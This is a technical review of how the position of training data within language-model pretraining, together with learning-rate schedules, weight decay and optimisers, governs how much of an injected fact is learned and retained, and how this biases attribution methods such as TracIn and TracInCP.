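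Weight decay may also affect how much the model learns from each step. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes that it keeps the parameters small, so that an update of a given size changes the model more. One test used a constant learning rate followed by learning-rate decay. A model with weight decay of 0.1 finished with a higher loss than one with none when the learning-rate decay took up 10% of the run, but a lower loss when it took up 30%. Adjusting weight decay to obtain a particular $\tau$ may therefore change both how strongly the model learns a fact and how long it retains it.

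It is also unclear whether heavier weight decay makes a model forget more overall. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that heavier decay narrowed the gap between a finished model's loss on unseen text and on training text, which suggests more forgetting. That gap is roughly the average depth of the re-evaluation curve. But Bergsma and colleagues found about the same total depth across different values of $\tau$, and shorter timescales made the dip narrower and deeper. This suggests that weight decay mainly changes which part of the run the model retains.

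### Moving code to each tenth of the run

Bergsma and colleagues then tested whether data has the most effect where the curve is lowest. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, 45 billion from a general mixture without GitHub code and 5 billion from a code-rich mixture that was 30% GitHub code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. They measured each model's loss on unseen text from the code-rich mixture.

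Under all three schedules, the best position for the code was the tenth of the run with the lowest average re-evaluation loss. Only this position beat spreading the code evenly through the run. Replacing general text with code there also raised the model's loss on unseen general text more than in any other tenth.

When the learning rate dropped suddenly to 1% of its peak at 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop. The ordinary training loss suggests the opposite, since it falls quickly after the drop. The earlier position is better because the weight of a new update falls a hundredfold at the drop, and the small steps that follow hardly shrink the earlier updates. The reported settings imply a $\tau$ of about 0.1, at which the last 30% of the run removes only about 3% of the weight of the updates before it.

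**Linear decay to a tenth of the peak.** The lowest part of the curve again identified the best position.

With linear decay to zero, the last tenth of the run was best, although the curve turned upwards at the very end. A prediction from the update weights alone would have been wrong, because with $\tau$ at about 0.1 they peak around 70% of the way through the run. In the fitted formula, an $m$ of about 4 is enough to move the lowest point from 70% to 90%.

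Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that a low learning rate can waste data seen late in training. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens sorted from worst to best. At a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat a random one. The advantage shrank when the decay phase was longer or ended at a lower rate, and part of it remained when the rate fell only to about a third of its peak.

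The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes adding curated data to the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had been constant until then and decayed over that last 10%. With a cosine schedule, whose rate was already close to its minimum, the average benchmark score fell slightly. The report suggests that the learning rate may have been too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

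Decaying the learning rate before training ends still helps. In all 19 sets of runs in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the best decay began well after the specialised data entered. It took up 10% to 40% of the time between the data's entry and the end of training. The high rate let the model learn from the data, and the short decay then averaged out the noise in its updates.

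### Facts injected in the last steps

Very late in a decay to zero, an update has little weight because it is small. Under linear decay with $\tau = 0.04$, an update with 1% of the run remaining has about 8% of the weight of the highest-weighted update. With 0.1% remaining (100 steps in a 100,000-step run), the figure is below 1%.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model may be an example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports what happened when Meta used the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks during annealing, a final phase in which the learning rate falls to zero. The 8-billion-parameter model's performance on unseen problems improved by 24.0% on GSM8k, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH set. The gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible, which Meta attributes to the larger model's ability to reason well enough without such examples.

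Bergsma and colleagues point instead to the learning-rate schedule. The 405-billion-parameter model's annealing phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three optimizer steps. The learning rate had already fallen to 0.0000008, a hundredth of its peak, and these steps took it to zero. Those batches could hardly have changed the model, whatever its reasoning ability. This explanation assumes that the benchmark test used the same short phase as the released model. Meta's account of the test does not give the length of the phase it used, so both explanations remain possible.

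Bergsma and colleagues directly compared a late position with a slightly earlier one, using the 3.9-billion-parameter model that had trained on 900 billion tokens. They raised its learning rate from zero and decayed it linearly to zero again over 18 billion tokens of continued pretraining. They inserted 1.3 billion tokens of math-rich text either from step 1,980 of 3,303 or over the last 234 steps. The learning rate was about 40% of its new peak at the start of the earlier position and 7% at the start of the later one. The earlier position gave a lower loss on unseen mathematical text at all three peak rates tested. The differences were small, as expected with so little data. At the highest peak rate, both versions did worse than the original model.

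AdamW's smoothing of gradients further weakens the effect of passages seen in the last few steps. With the setting in these experiments, a new gradient contributes a tenth of its strength at its own step and the rest over the following steps. A passage in the last batch therefore loses nine tenths of an already small effect.

In an injection test, a fact injected in the last steps of a learning-rate decay to zero may barely be learned. Before asking an attribution method to find such a fact, researchers should compare the final model's answer with the answer from the same run without the injected passage. If the two hardly differ, a low score for the passage is correct and should not be counted as a miss. Injecting the fact earlier in the decay, or using a schedule that stops well above zero, avoids the problem.

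### Why low loss does not measure an effect

A low re-evaluation loss shows that the final model predicts a batch well. The model might have done so without training on that batch, either because the text is easy to predict or because other documents contain similar content. The batch's effect is the difference between the final model's loss on the batch and the loss of a model trained without it, and re-evaluation measures only the first.

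Averaging over many batches in random order partly solves this. The loss on unseen batches from the same mixture shows what the loss on the seen batches would have been without training on them. The average difference in loss between batches seen at a given position and unseen batches estimates how much training on a batch at that position lowers the loss on it. However, each batch in the placement experiments held about a million tokens, and the difference measures the effect on the loss for their exact wording. An injection test measures how one passage affects the answer to a question, which may be phrased quite differently from the passage.

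In the experiments, models that retained their training text better did not always gain more usable knowledge. During continued pretraining, the highest learning rate gave the lowest re-evaluation loss but the worst loss on unseen mathematical text. Across the three schedules in the code experiments, positions with similar re-evaluation losses could differ in how well the model predicted unseen code. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that some settings encourage a model to memorise the text, while others help it learn something more general. The curve is therefore a guide to timing within one training configuration, but a poor basis for comparing configurations.

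A batch may also matter even if the model retains nothing specific from it. Wang and colleagues' method for tracing influence through training assigned a large influence to batches from the warmup period, while re-evaluation curves show almost no retention of them. Bergsma and colleagues propose using the curve as a low-compute check on attribution scores, and they treat this disagreement as a reason for caution about the early scores. Both findings could still be correct, because an early batch can change what the model learns from later ones even if the model doesn't retain the early batch itself.

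## Choosing when to inject: what experiments have measured

An injection test depends on how well a model learns and retains a single fact, which re-evaluation curves don't show because they describe whole batches. Several research groups have inserted the same material at different points in training and tracked what the model learned and forgot. In their experiments, most of what a model gains from an isolated exposure fades, usually more slowly once the learning rate has fallen. The groups appear to disagree about whether models learn new facts as readily late in training as they do early on.

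### Fictional passages at three stages of training

For the experiment with the Martian government, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 120 fictional passages and fifteen test sentences for each. They resumed OLMo from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimiser's running averages and its place in the learning-rate schedule. From each checkpoint they trained for 2,500 steps of about 4 million tokens. Forty passages entered the data once, at the start. Another forty entered ten times word for word, at intervals of 100 steps, and the last forty entered ten times in different paraphrases. For the last 1,500 steps the model trained only on ordinary text, which was the same for every checkpoint.

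A model does not finish learning from a passage in one step, because AdamW spreads each gradient over several updates. The researchers therefore looked for the highest log probability of the correct ending within 50 steps of an injection. They call the rise from just before the injection to that peak its *effectivity*. *Retainability* is the share of the total improvement still present $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last injection:

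$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}+t)-\ell(t_{\text{pre}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}})-\ell(t_{\text{pre}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the ending, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the moment before the model first saw the passage. If a single injection raises $\ell$ from −6.0 to −5.0, its effectivity is 1.0. If $\ell$ later falls to −5.7, retainability is 0.3.

The peak is the best of 50 noisy values for each test sentence, so some of the drop that follows is a return to the average. Retainability also compares the model with its own earlier state rather than with a parallel run that never saw the passage, so any general drift in how the model predicts such sentences counts as learning or forgetting.

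Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not improve between the early and late checkpoints of either model. The larger model's learning rate fell from 0.000280 at the early checkpoint to 0.000101 at the late one, which could have hidden an improvement. To test this, the researchers trained all three checkpoints at one constant rate, the average of their starting rates, and effectivity still did not improve.

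Verbatim repetition raised the probabilities more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot the repeated wording faster. By step 2,000, the two groups had similar gains. A test of verbatim recall soon after injection would therefore overstate the advantage of repeating the same document.

### Forgetting on a logarithmic clock

Each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the peak removed roughly the same share of the improvement:

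$$R(t_2)-R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The decay constant $a$ measures how fast the model forgets. With $a=0.26$, the model loses 26% of the improvement between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and another 26% between 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although they fit a straight line against the logarithm of time. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for verbatim and paraphrased test sentences, and more than 65% for sentences that combine several facts.

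The one-direction example predicted exponential forgetting, in which equal numbers of steps remove equal proportions of what is left. Logarithmic forgetting can still arise from many such directions together. Suppose that a passage's effect spreads over curvatures $h$ from $h_{\min}$ to $h_{\max}$, with weight proportional to $1/h$, and that the learning rate is constant. The effect remaining after $t$ steps is then proportional to

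$$\int_{h_{\min}}^{h_{\max}}\frac{1}{h}\,e^{-\eta h t}\,dh \;\approx\; \ln\frac{1}{\eta\,h_{\min}\,t}-0.58$$

as long as $t$ is much larger than $1/(\eta h_{\max})$ and much smaller than $1/(\eta h_{\min})$. Over that range, the effect falls in a straight line against $\log t$. Nobody has measured whether a passage's effect really has this distribution.

The table shows the decay constants for verbatim test sentences after verbatim repetition, all in the 7-billion-parameter model.

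| Training conditions | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled learning rate, 2,048 sequences per batch | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Same constant rate, 128 sequences per batch | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Scheduled starting rate, 128 sequences per batch | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Under the original conditions, forgetting was slowest at the late checkpoint, but the practical difference was modest. The fitted lines imply that after 1,500 steps, 31% of the improvement remained at the early checkpoint and 36% at the late one. With paraphrased injections, the late checkpoint's advantage was smaller or absent; the decay constant for paraphrased test sentences was 0.20 at the early checkpoint and 0.21 at the late one.

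Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting at the late checkpoint to its lower learning rate, because the difference vanished when all three checkpoints trained at the same rate. But in that control they also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 to save computing. With the small batch, the late checkpoint had no advantage even when each checkpoint kept its own learning rate (last row of the table), so equalising the rates cannot be what removed the advantage. In these last runs they also reset the optimiser's running averages, which complicates the comparison further. The control is compatible with the learning-rate explanation but does not isolate the learning rate.

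### The proposed learnability threshold

If the straight line for verbatim repetition is extended, the improvement reaches zero after about 100 billion further tokens at the early checkpoint and about 390 billion at the late one. From this, Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold*, a maximum interval between appearances of a fact. If the fact returns within that interval, part of the previous improvement remains and the gains accumulate. Otherwise, no improvement is left to build on, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know common facts and miss rare ones.

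Chang and colleagues followed the passages for about 6 billion tokens after the last injection, so these estimates extend the line to at least 16 times that range. They also assume that the line stays straight, whereas in the calculation with many curvatures, forgetting eventually becomes exponential and the effect approaches zero without reaching it. The researchers warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimates, partly because related facts elsewhere in the data can support or contradict the fact in question.

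They also conclude that small batches shorten the threshold, by dozens of times in some cases. Most of that difference arises because the threshold is measured in tokens. At the middle checkpoint, shrinking the batch cut the estimated time to complete forgetting from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37, but only from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. At the early checkpoint, the small-batch estimate was longer in steps than the large-batch one, at 33,000 against 24,000. The number of later updates is therefore a better guide to forgetting in an injection test than the number of later tokens.

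A fact injected once, well before the end of a long run, may leave too little trace in the final model for any attribution method to detect. How much remains depends on the learning rate during the rest of the run. Banaei and colleagues found that a fifth of the early documents' initial effect remained after about 50 billion tokens, in a run whose learning rate fell to zero. Chang and colleagues' line for the early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, where the learning rate was still high, implies that 8% of the initial effect would remain after the same number of tokens. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the difference.

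### One batch at several injection steps

Another design compares each injected run with a run that never saw the material. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, removed one batch of 64 sequences from their training data and trained a 110-million-parameter model without it. They then resumed training from several checkpoints, inserted the batch, and continued to the end. At any step, the difference between the two runs' losses on the batch is the batch's remaining effect on the loss for its own text. At the last step, this difference is close to the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, but for a whole batch.

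With AdamW and a cosine schedule, the loss on the batch dropped sharply after the injection and then climbed back. Batches inserted later left a larger gap at the end of training. Because late batches have less training after them, the researchers also followed 23 batches from different points in the run for up to 10,000 steps each. Over equal stretches of training, the model forgot the late ones more slowly, especially those from after step 180,000 of 256,000. By then the learning rate had fallen to about a fifth of its peak.

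Forgetting may have slowed because the falling learning rate protected recent batches from later updates, or because long training had brought the model to a region where the gradients of different batches overlap less, so that later batches disturb earlier ones less. To separate these explanations, the researchers held the learning rate at 0.001 for 247,000 steps after warmup and then lowered it linearly over the last 50,000. If long training were enough, the model should have retained batches from late in the constant phase. Instead, by the end of the run it had forgotten the batch inserted before the decay and retained only those inserted from the start of the decay onward.

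The update weights from AdamW's running average predict a similar pattern. The researchers used a weight decay of 0.1 for models of this size, so an update's weight falls by a factor of 2.7 every 10,000 steps while the learning rate is constant. The table lists the weights the formula gives for their schedule, where 1 is the weight of an update made at the peak learning rate and never shrunk by weight decay.

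| When the model sees the batch | Weight of the update in the final model |
|---|---|
| 50,000 steps before the decay starts | 0.0006 |
| At the start of the decay | 0.08 |
| 55% of the way through the decay | 0.27 |
| 90% of the way through the decay | 0.10 |

Weight decay alone could therefore erase what the model learned during most of the constant phase. A run with a smaller product of learning rate and weight decay might retain more of it. Position and schedule are also partly confounded in this experiment, because every batch in the decay phase has fewer than 50,000 steps after it. Inserting a batch equally far from the end of a run without learning-rate decay would help separate the two effects.

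Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that a model trained with a long cosine decay might retain more of its training data than one trained at a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. If so, the schedule affects how much of the run is usable for an injection test. When the learning rate decays only over the last tenth of the run, facts injected during the first nine tenths may have almost no effect left to attribute.

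### The optimiser also changes forgetting

Pagliardini and colleagues propose AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a second, much slower running average of gradients to AdamW. The latest six or so gradients carry half the weight in AdamW's average, compared with about the latest 6,900 in the slow one. When they repeated the batch experiment with AdEMAMix, the loss on the injected batch fell less abruptly than with AdamW, rose again more slowly, and finished further below the loss of the run without the batch. For some batches injected late in training, the loss kept falling for thousands of steps after the model saw them.

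The slow average partly explains this. A batch's gradient keeps contributing to updates long after its own step, so its effect builds up while the model is forgetting the batch. At the optimiser's final setting, the slow average delivers about 10% of a gradient's total contribution within 1,000 steps and 63% within 10,000. A fact injected in the last 1,000 steps would receive only about a tenth of the slow contribution, even if the learning rate were constant. An attribution method that covers only the step at which the model saw the document would miss most of this optimiser's effect.

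A follow-up, *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026), points to another mechanism. It compared AdEMAMix with AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model, using the same constant learning rate and weight decay for both. The updates were nearly equal in size, but AdEMAMix's parameters grew to about six times the length of AdamW's. Modern language models rescale values between layers, so for many groups of parameters the loss depends almost entirely on the direction of the parameter vector rather than its length. An update of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. AdEMAMix's parameters therefore changed direction about six times more slowly, as if the learning rate had decayed.

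To test how much this matters, Graldi and colleagues rescaled AdamW's parameters after every step to the lengths recorded in an AdEMAMix run. This recovered most of AdEMAMix's advantage in validation loss, and rescaling AdEMAMix's parameters to AdamW's lengths removed most of it. They did not measure the forgetting of a particular batch. Still, their result means that AdEMAMix's slower forgetting cannot be attributed to long gradient memory alone, because smaller effective steps would also protect old batches. Repeating the batch injections with exchanged parameter lengths would show how much each mechanism contributes. Two runs with the same learning-rate schedule but different optimisers can have different timing profiles.

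### Confining insertions to part of a run

*Hubble* trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only when the inserted text appeared. One model received it during the first half of training, one during the second half, and the other four each during a different quarter. The text included book passages, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions. For most kinds of text, the researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the training tokens.

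When the text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Checkpoints saved during the run showed that the model learned the text, then forgot it after the insertions stopped. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised more of it than a model that saw the same insertions spread over the whole run.

Comparing the first and last quarters is fair because both models saw the same number of copies, equally close together. The last-quarter model could have memorised more than the model with evenly spread copies because its copies were more recent, closer together, or both. An item with 256 copies appears about once every 98 million tokens when the copies fall within one quarter, and about once every 390 million when they cover the whole run. According to Chang and colleagues, closer spacing leaves less time for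 forgetting between copies.

Another *Hubble* comparison put the same insertions into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised less in the longer run on nearly every task. In that run, the copies were five times as far apart, and the last ones had, on average, more training after them.

The *Hubble* models forgot text inserted in the first quarter of training, which roughly agrees with the extrapolation from OLMo. For verbatim repetition in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, Chang and colleagues' extrapolated lines reach zero after about 40 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint and 60 billion at the late one. In *Hubble*, at least 75 billion tokens of training followed the first-quarter text. The agreement is encouraging, but the models were trained on different data, and *Hubble*'s design cannot separate the effect of the learning rate from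 that of later training.

Whether a fact counts as "not memorised" also depends on the test. The researchers measured the loss on some of the text, and for the rest they checked whether the model preferred or produced the right answer. They describe the results as lower bounds on what a model retains. In one of their comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia passages that appeared four times had a detectably lower loss, but there was no sign of memorisation on a test of exact recitation until passages appeared sixteen times. A fact seen in the first quarter of training might therefore slightly affect the final model's loss, and an attribution method could in principle detect that effect, even if the model can't recite the fact.

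### Do later checkpoints learn new facts less well?

Chang and colleagues found that immediate learning stayed about the same from the early to the late checkpoint. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) used the same fictional passages, with a few additions, but reported in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that later checkpoints acquire new facts less well. They trained OLMo checkpoints for another 1,600 steps on 210 million tokens of medical abstracts, inserting 70 passages in ten paraphrases each and 60 others once.

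Their proposed cause lies in the model's feed-forward layers, which combine many stored vectors, weighting each by how strongly the input activates it. *Knowledge entropy* measures how evenly the model uses these vectors. It fell steadily during pretraining as the model relied on fewer of them. The researchers suggest that new facts then have to overwrite the same heavily used vectors. Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with the acquisition of new facts.

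The acquisition score is the percentage by which the average log probability of the correct endings moved towards zero during the added training. The table gives this score for the 1-billion-parameter model at three peak learning rates for that training.

| Peak learning rate | Step 118,000 | Step 369,000 | Step 554,000 | Step 738,000 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
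| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different parts of the run. One OLMo step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so Chang and colleagues' middle and late checkpoints for this model fall at about steps 118,000 and 358,000. Kim and colleagues found almost no change over that interval in their main setting, which used a learning rate of 0.0004. The decline comes later, where Chang and colleagues had no checkpoint. Their late checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model was also only about 64% of the way through its full run, and Kim and colleagues report a decline for that model too.

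The learning rate accounts for much of the remaining decline. OLMo's own schedule had lowered the rate by the final checkpoint, and the main setting raised it back to 0.0004. Chang and colleagues' control used about half that rate. At 0.0001, the decline disappears, and the final checkpoint does slightly better than the earliest one. Kim and colleagues stress that it still does worse than the mid-stage checkpoint, at step 369,000, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points. At 0.001, the decline is much steeper. The late model's worse results seem to come more from the large rise in the learning rate than from difficulty learning new facts.

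The gap between the earliest and final checkpoints also depended on the text around the passages. It shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 3.4 when ordinary web pages replaced medical abstracts. Chang and colleagues continued with OLMo's own pretraining data, which required even less adjustment.

Final-stage models did worst both on passages they saw once and on those they saw in ten paraphrases, so repetition explains little of the difference. With single exposures, the final checkpoint assigned the correct endings a lower probability at the end of the added training than at the start. It may have briefly learned these passages and then forgotten them, but a score taken only at the end cannot show this.

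That difference in measurement could reconcile the two findings even where the checkpoints match. Effectivity measures the peak improvement soon after an injection, whereas Kim and colleagues' score also reflects what the model forgets by the end. In Chang and colleagues' constant-rate control, which used the same number of sequences per batch, effectivity did not improve with training stage, but the decay constant was 0.29 at the early checkpoint and 0.35 at the late one. If both decay lines start at the same height, the late model retains about 19 percentage points less of its improvement after 1,500 steps. A test at the end would then show worse acquisition in the late model, although both models had learned equally well at first.

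At a learning rate of 0.0004, the gains recomputed from the reported log probabilities are 0.095 for the earliest checkpoint and 0.070 for the final one, with nearly the same starting value for both. The decline in that setting is therefore real and not an effect of the percentage scale.

Kim and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the less active half of the vectors in the final model. This improved acquisition, which supports a role for knowledge entropy. But the altered model still did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change tended to harm early and middle checkpoints. The evidence that knowledge entropy is the main cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the learning rate, which the researchers varied directly.

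These results also come from a model that trained for a very long time. Kim and colleagues estimate that OLMo's ability to acquire facts improves until about step 118,000 and then declines. Pythia 1.4B, which trained on about a tenth as many tokens, finished before reaching a comparable point. In a short pretraining run, late checkpoints may therefore learn injected facts better than early ones.

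### What each injection point buys and costs

Injecting facts early in a full run tests knowledge that survived most of pretraining, which is what many users of attribution care about. Little of a single exposure may survive, though. Repeating each fact strengthens the signal but makes its timing less precise, and Yu and colleagues found with TRAK that more source documents can make each one harder to recover. The alternative is to inject many different facts once each and average over them.

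A long constant phase in the schedule is a good place to study forgetting, because facts injected during it share a learning rate. Pagliardini and colleagues' results suggest that the injections should fall within roughly one or two AdamW timescales of the decay, or there will be nothing left to compare.

Facts injected during learning-rate decay are easier to detect, and the experiment can start from a checkpoint near the end of training. Bergsma and colleagues' experiments with code data suggest that the best position depends on the schedule and may come before the learning rate gets very low. However, a difference in results between two positions reflects both the learning rate and the amount of training left. If all the facts are injected during the decay, the test also doesn't measure how a method treats early documents.

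Resuming from checkpoints and stopping soon afterwards takes much less compute. Chang and colleagues' 2,500 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model took about three days on eight A100 GPUs and were less than half a percent of OLMo's full run. Short runs measure immediate learning and the first part of forgetting, but not the effect on the final model. Extending the forgetting curve to the end of training requires assumptions about its shape and about the influence of the learning-rate schedule.

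Adding facts to a finished model requires no intermediate checkpoints, but researchers have to raise the learning rate again, which can damage the model. When Kim and colleagues trained the final OLMo checkpoint at a peak rate of 0.0004, its average score on six standard benchmarks fell by 19.5%, compared with 7.3% at 0.0001. With a large batch and very little warmup, the model's predictions for the fictional passages became far worse than before training. A low learning rate, a proper warmup and text similar to the original data reduce the damage. Even then, the model learns the injected facts under a second learning-rate schedule, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of the original schedule.

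The most direct way to measure a true timing profile is Pagliardini and colleagues' branching design, which trains a separate continuation from each injection step and one run without the material. The compute it needs depends on where the branches start. Ten branches at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% of training add up to five full runs, plus one for the comparison. The early branches use most of this compute, since a branch at 5% repeats nearly all of training.

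A design that takes less compute uses only two runs, one with many different facts injected at random steps and one clean. Because the runs differ in every injection, comparing them can't give the exact effect of each fact, only averages over many facts at each position. The design also assumes that the facts do not affect one another. *Hubble* offers some support for this, since models that received only the copyright, privacy or benchmark material memorised it about as well as the model that received all three. Facts about the same invented person or place could still interfere with one another, so each fact needs its own subject.

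## Scoring with gradients from saved checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the method behind the earlier voice-assistant example. Later papers usually cite the paper as Pruthi and colleagues. TracIn scores a training document by comparing its gradient with the query's gradient at points along the training run. Its step-by-step form gives too high a score to documents containing invented facts injected early if later training erodes those facts. The form researchers normally run takes less compute but can favour facts injected late instead.

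### The drop in loss at each step

Suppose that each training step uses a single example. Any change in the query's loss at that step is then due to that example, so its ideal influence is the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that used it:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\left[\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

The scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training.

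Real steps use batches, so the drop has to be divided among the examples. A small move changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the move, and plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the sum of the examples' gradients, scaled by $-\eta_t/B$. Each example therefore gets its own term of the sum:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z\in\mathcal{B}_t}\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

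The approximation can be very good for a single step. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual drops in loss.

For a document used once in training, at step $s$, this score has the same learning rate and example gradient as the unrolled formula derived earlier. But it leaves out the product of all later updates and uses the query's gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end of training.

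Leaving out the later updates favours early facts. In the earlier retainability example, an injection raised the log probability of the answer by 1.0, and 0.3 of that gain remained. TracIn gives the passage a score of 1.0 and splits −0.7 among the later documents. If the log probability would have stayed the same without the passage, the passage's effect on the final model is 0.3.

The error can be very large. In the one-direction model with linear decay, TracIn's score is proportional to $r$, the share of the run still to come, while the real effect is proportional to $r\,e^{-ar^2/2}$. With $a=25$, a fact injected 90% of the way through the run has about 330 times the effect of one injected 20% of the way through, but receives an eighth of the score.

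Garima and colleagues deliberately designed TracIn to attribute the drops in loss during training. If a dataset contains two copies of a document, removing one may change nothing, even though the copies together taught the model something. TracIn credits each copy with the drop in loss at its own step. This is a reasonable way to explain how the loss fell during training, but a poor estimate of what each step left in the final model.

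The fast version of HyDRA, a related method, keeps a little more of the unrolled formula than TracIn does. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) shows that this version ignores curvature, which makes it nearly identical to TracIn. However, it uses the query's gradient at the end of training, and without needing any Hessians, it can include the shrinkage from weight decay, which is one way old updates fade.

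### From every step to a few checkpoints

Step-by-step TracIn requires the parameters at every training step, so Garima and colleagues proposed a version, TracInCP, that needs only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

Scoring with gradients from saved checkpoints assumes that the model visits every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints and that the learning rate is constant over that interval. The first assumption suits training with many passes and a checkpoint after each pass. In single-pass pretraining, the model sees a document in only one interval, but the score still sums a term for every checkpoint, including those saved before the model saw the document.

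Garima and colleagues offer another interpretation that covers this case, in which the sum approximates the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. *Simfluence* (2023) also describes the formula as a hypothetical gradient step on the example at each checkpoint.

On either reading, the formula does not include the step at which the model saw the example, so two identical texts get identical sums regardless of when they appeared in training. But their step-by-step scores can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to the survey. Garima and colleagues call the checkpoint version an improvement in one sense, because another run would use the examples in a different order. The survey likewise describes it as closer to an example's average influence over random orders.

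In an injection test, though, order is the variable under study. Timing can still affect the scores of different facts indirectly, as it can with influence functions, because training on a text changes its gradient at every later checkpoint.

### Two matched facts: a hypothetical example

Suppose a model trains on a passage stating one invented fact 20% of the way through the run, and on a passage stating another at 90%. The learning rate falls linearly to zero, and checkpoints are saved at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the run. For each fact, the dot product of the passage's gradient and the query's gradient is 1 before the model sees the passage and 0.25 afterwards.

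| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Product for early fact | Product for late fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.275 | 2.4 |

The late fact scores 1.9 times as high as the early one. The checkpoint at 10% adds the same amount to both sums, and the one at 100% adds nothing. The whole gap comes from the three checkpoints saved after the early fact and before the late one:

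$$2.4-1.275=(1-0.25)(0.7+0.5+0.3)=1.125$$

The late fact thus gains its advantage at checkpoints that it could not have influenced.

The checkpoint sum scores the late fact 1.9 times as high as the early one, which is a recency bias only if the real ratio of their effects is smaller. Banaei and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 1B suggest the effects can be equal, in which case the bias is 1.9-fold. In the one-direction model with $a=1$, the early fact has about six times the effect of the late one, so the bias is about elevenfold. The score matches the real ratio when $a$ is about 8.6. With $a=25$, the late fact's real advantage is far larger than 1.9, so the sum underestimates its relative effect.

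The checkpoint sum omits the two factors that make up a fact's real effect, which are the learning rate when the model saw the fact and the share of the resulting change that survived. Under a decaying schedule, omitting the learning rate favours late facts, while omitting the surviving share favours early ones. The shrinking gradients also bias the scores towards late facts, regardless of the real effects.

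### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the example with one part changed at a time. In the rows with forgetting, the early fact's product is 0.25 at 30% of the run and recovers to 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at the next three checkpoints.

| Change | Early fact | Late fact | Late score ÷ early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.275 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Equal weights for all checkpoints | 2.0 | 4.25 | 2.1 |
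| Only the checkpoints at 30%, 50% and 70% | 0.375 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Only the checkpoints at 10% and 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Forgetting | 1.55 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Forgetting, final checkpoint only, weight of 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product rises to 1.5 after exposure | 3.15 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| Only the first checkpoint after exposure | 0.2 | 0.0375 | 0.19 |
| Step-by-step TracIn | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

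The order reverses in four rows. In one of them, the gradient product rises after exposure, so the early fact gains from every checkpoint between the two injections. The product could rise if the two gradients become shorter but point in more similar directions, because the model now uses the same parameters for the passage and the question.

The last two rows restore information about when the model saw each fact. The row for the first checkpoint after exposure uses only that checkpoint's term, weighted by the average learning rate since the previous checkpoint. This is arguably the faithful version of TracInCP for a single-pass run, and anyone with a record of the training order can compute it. But like the step-by-step version, it favours early facts because it ignores the effect of later training.

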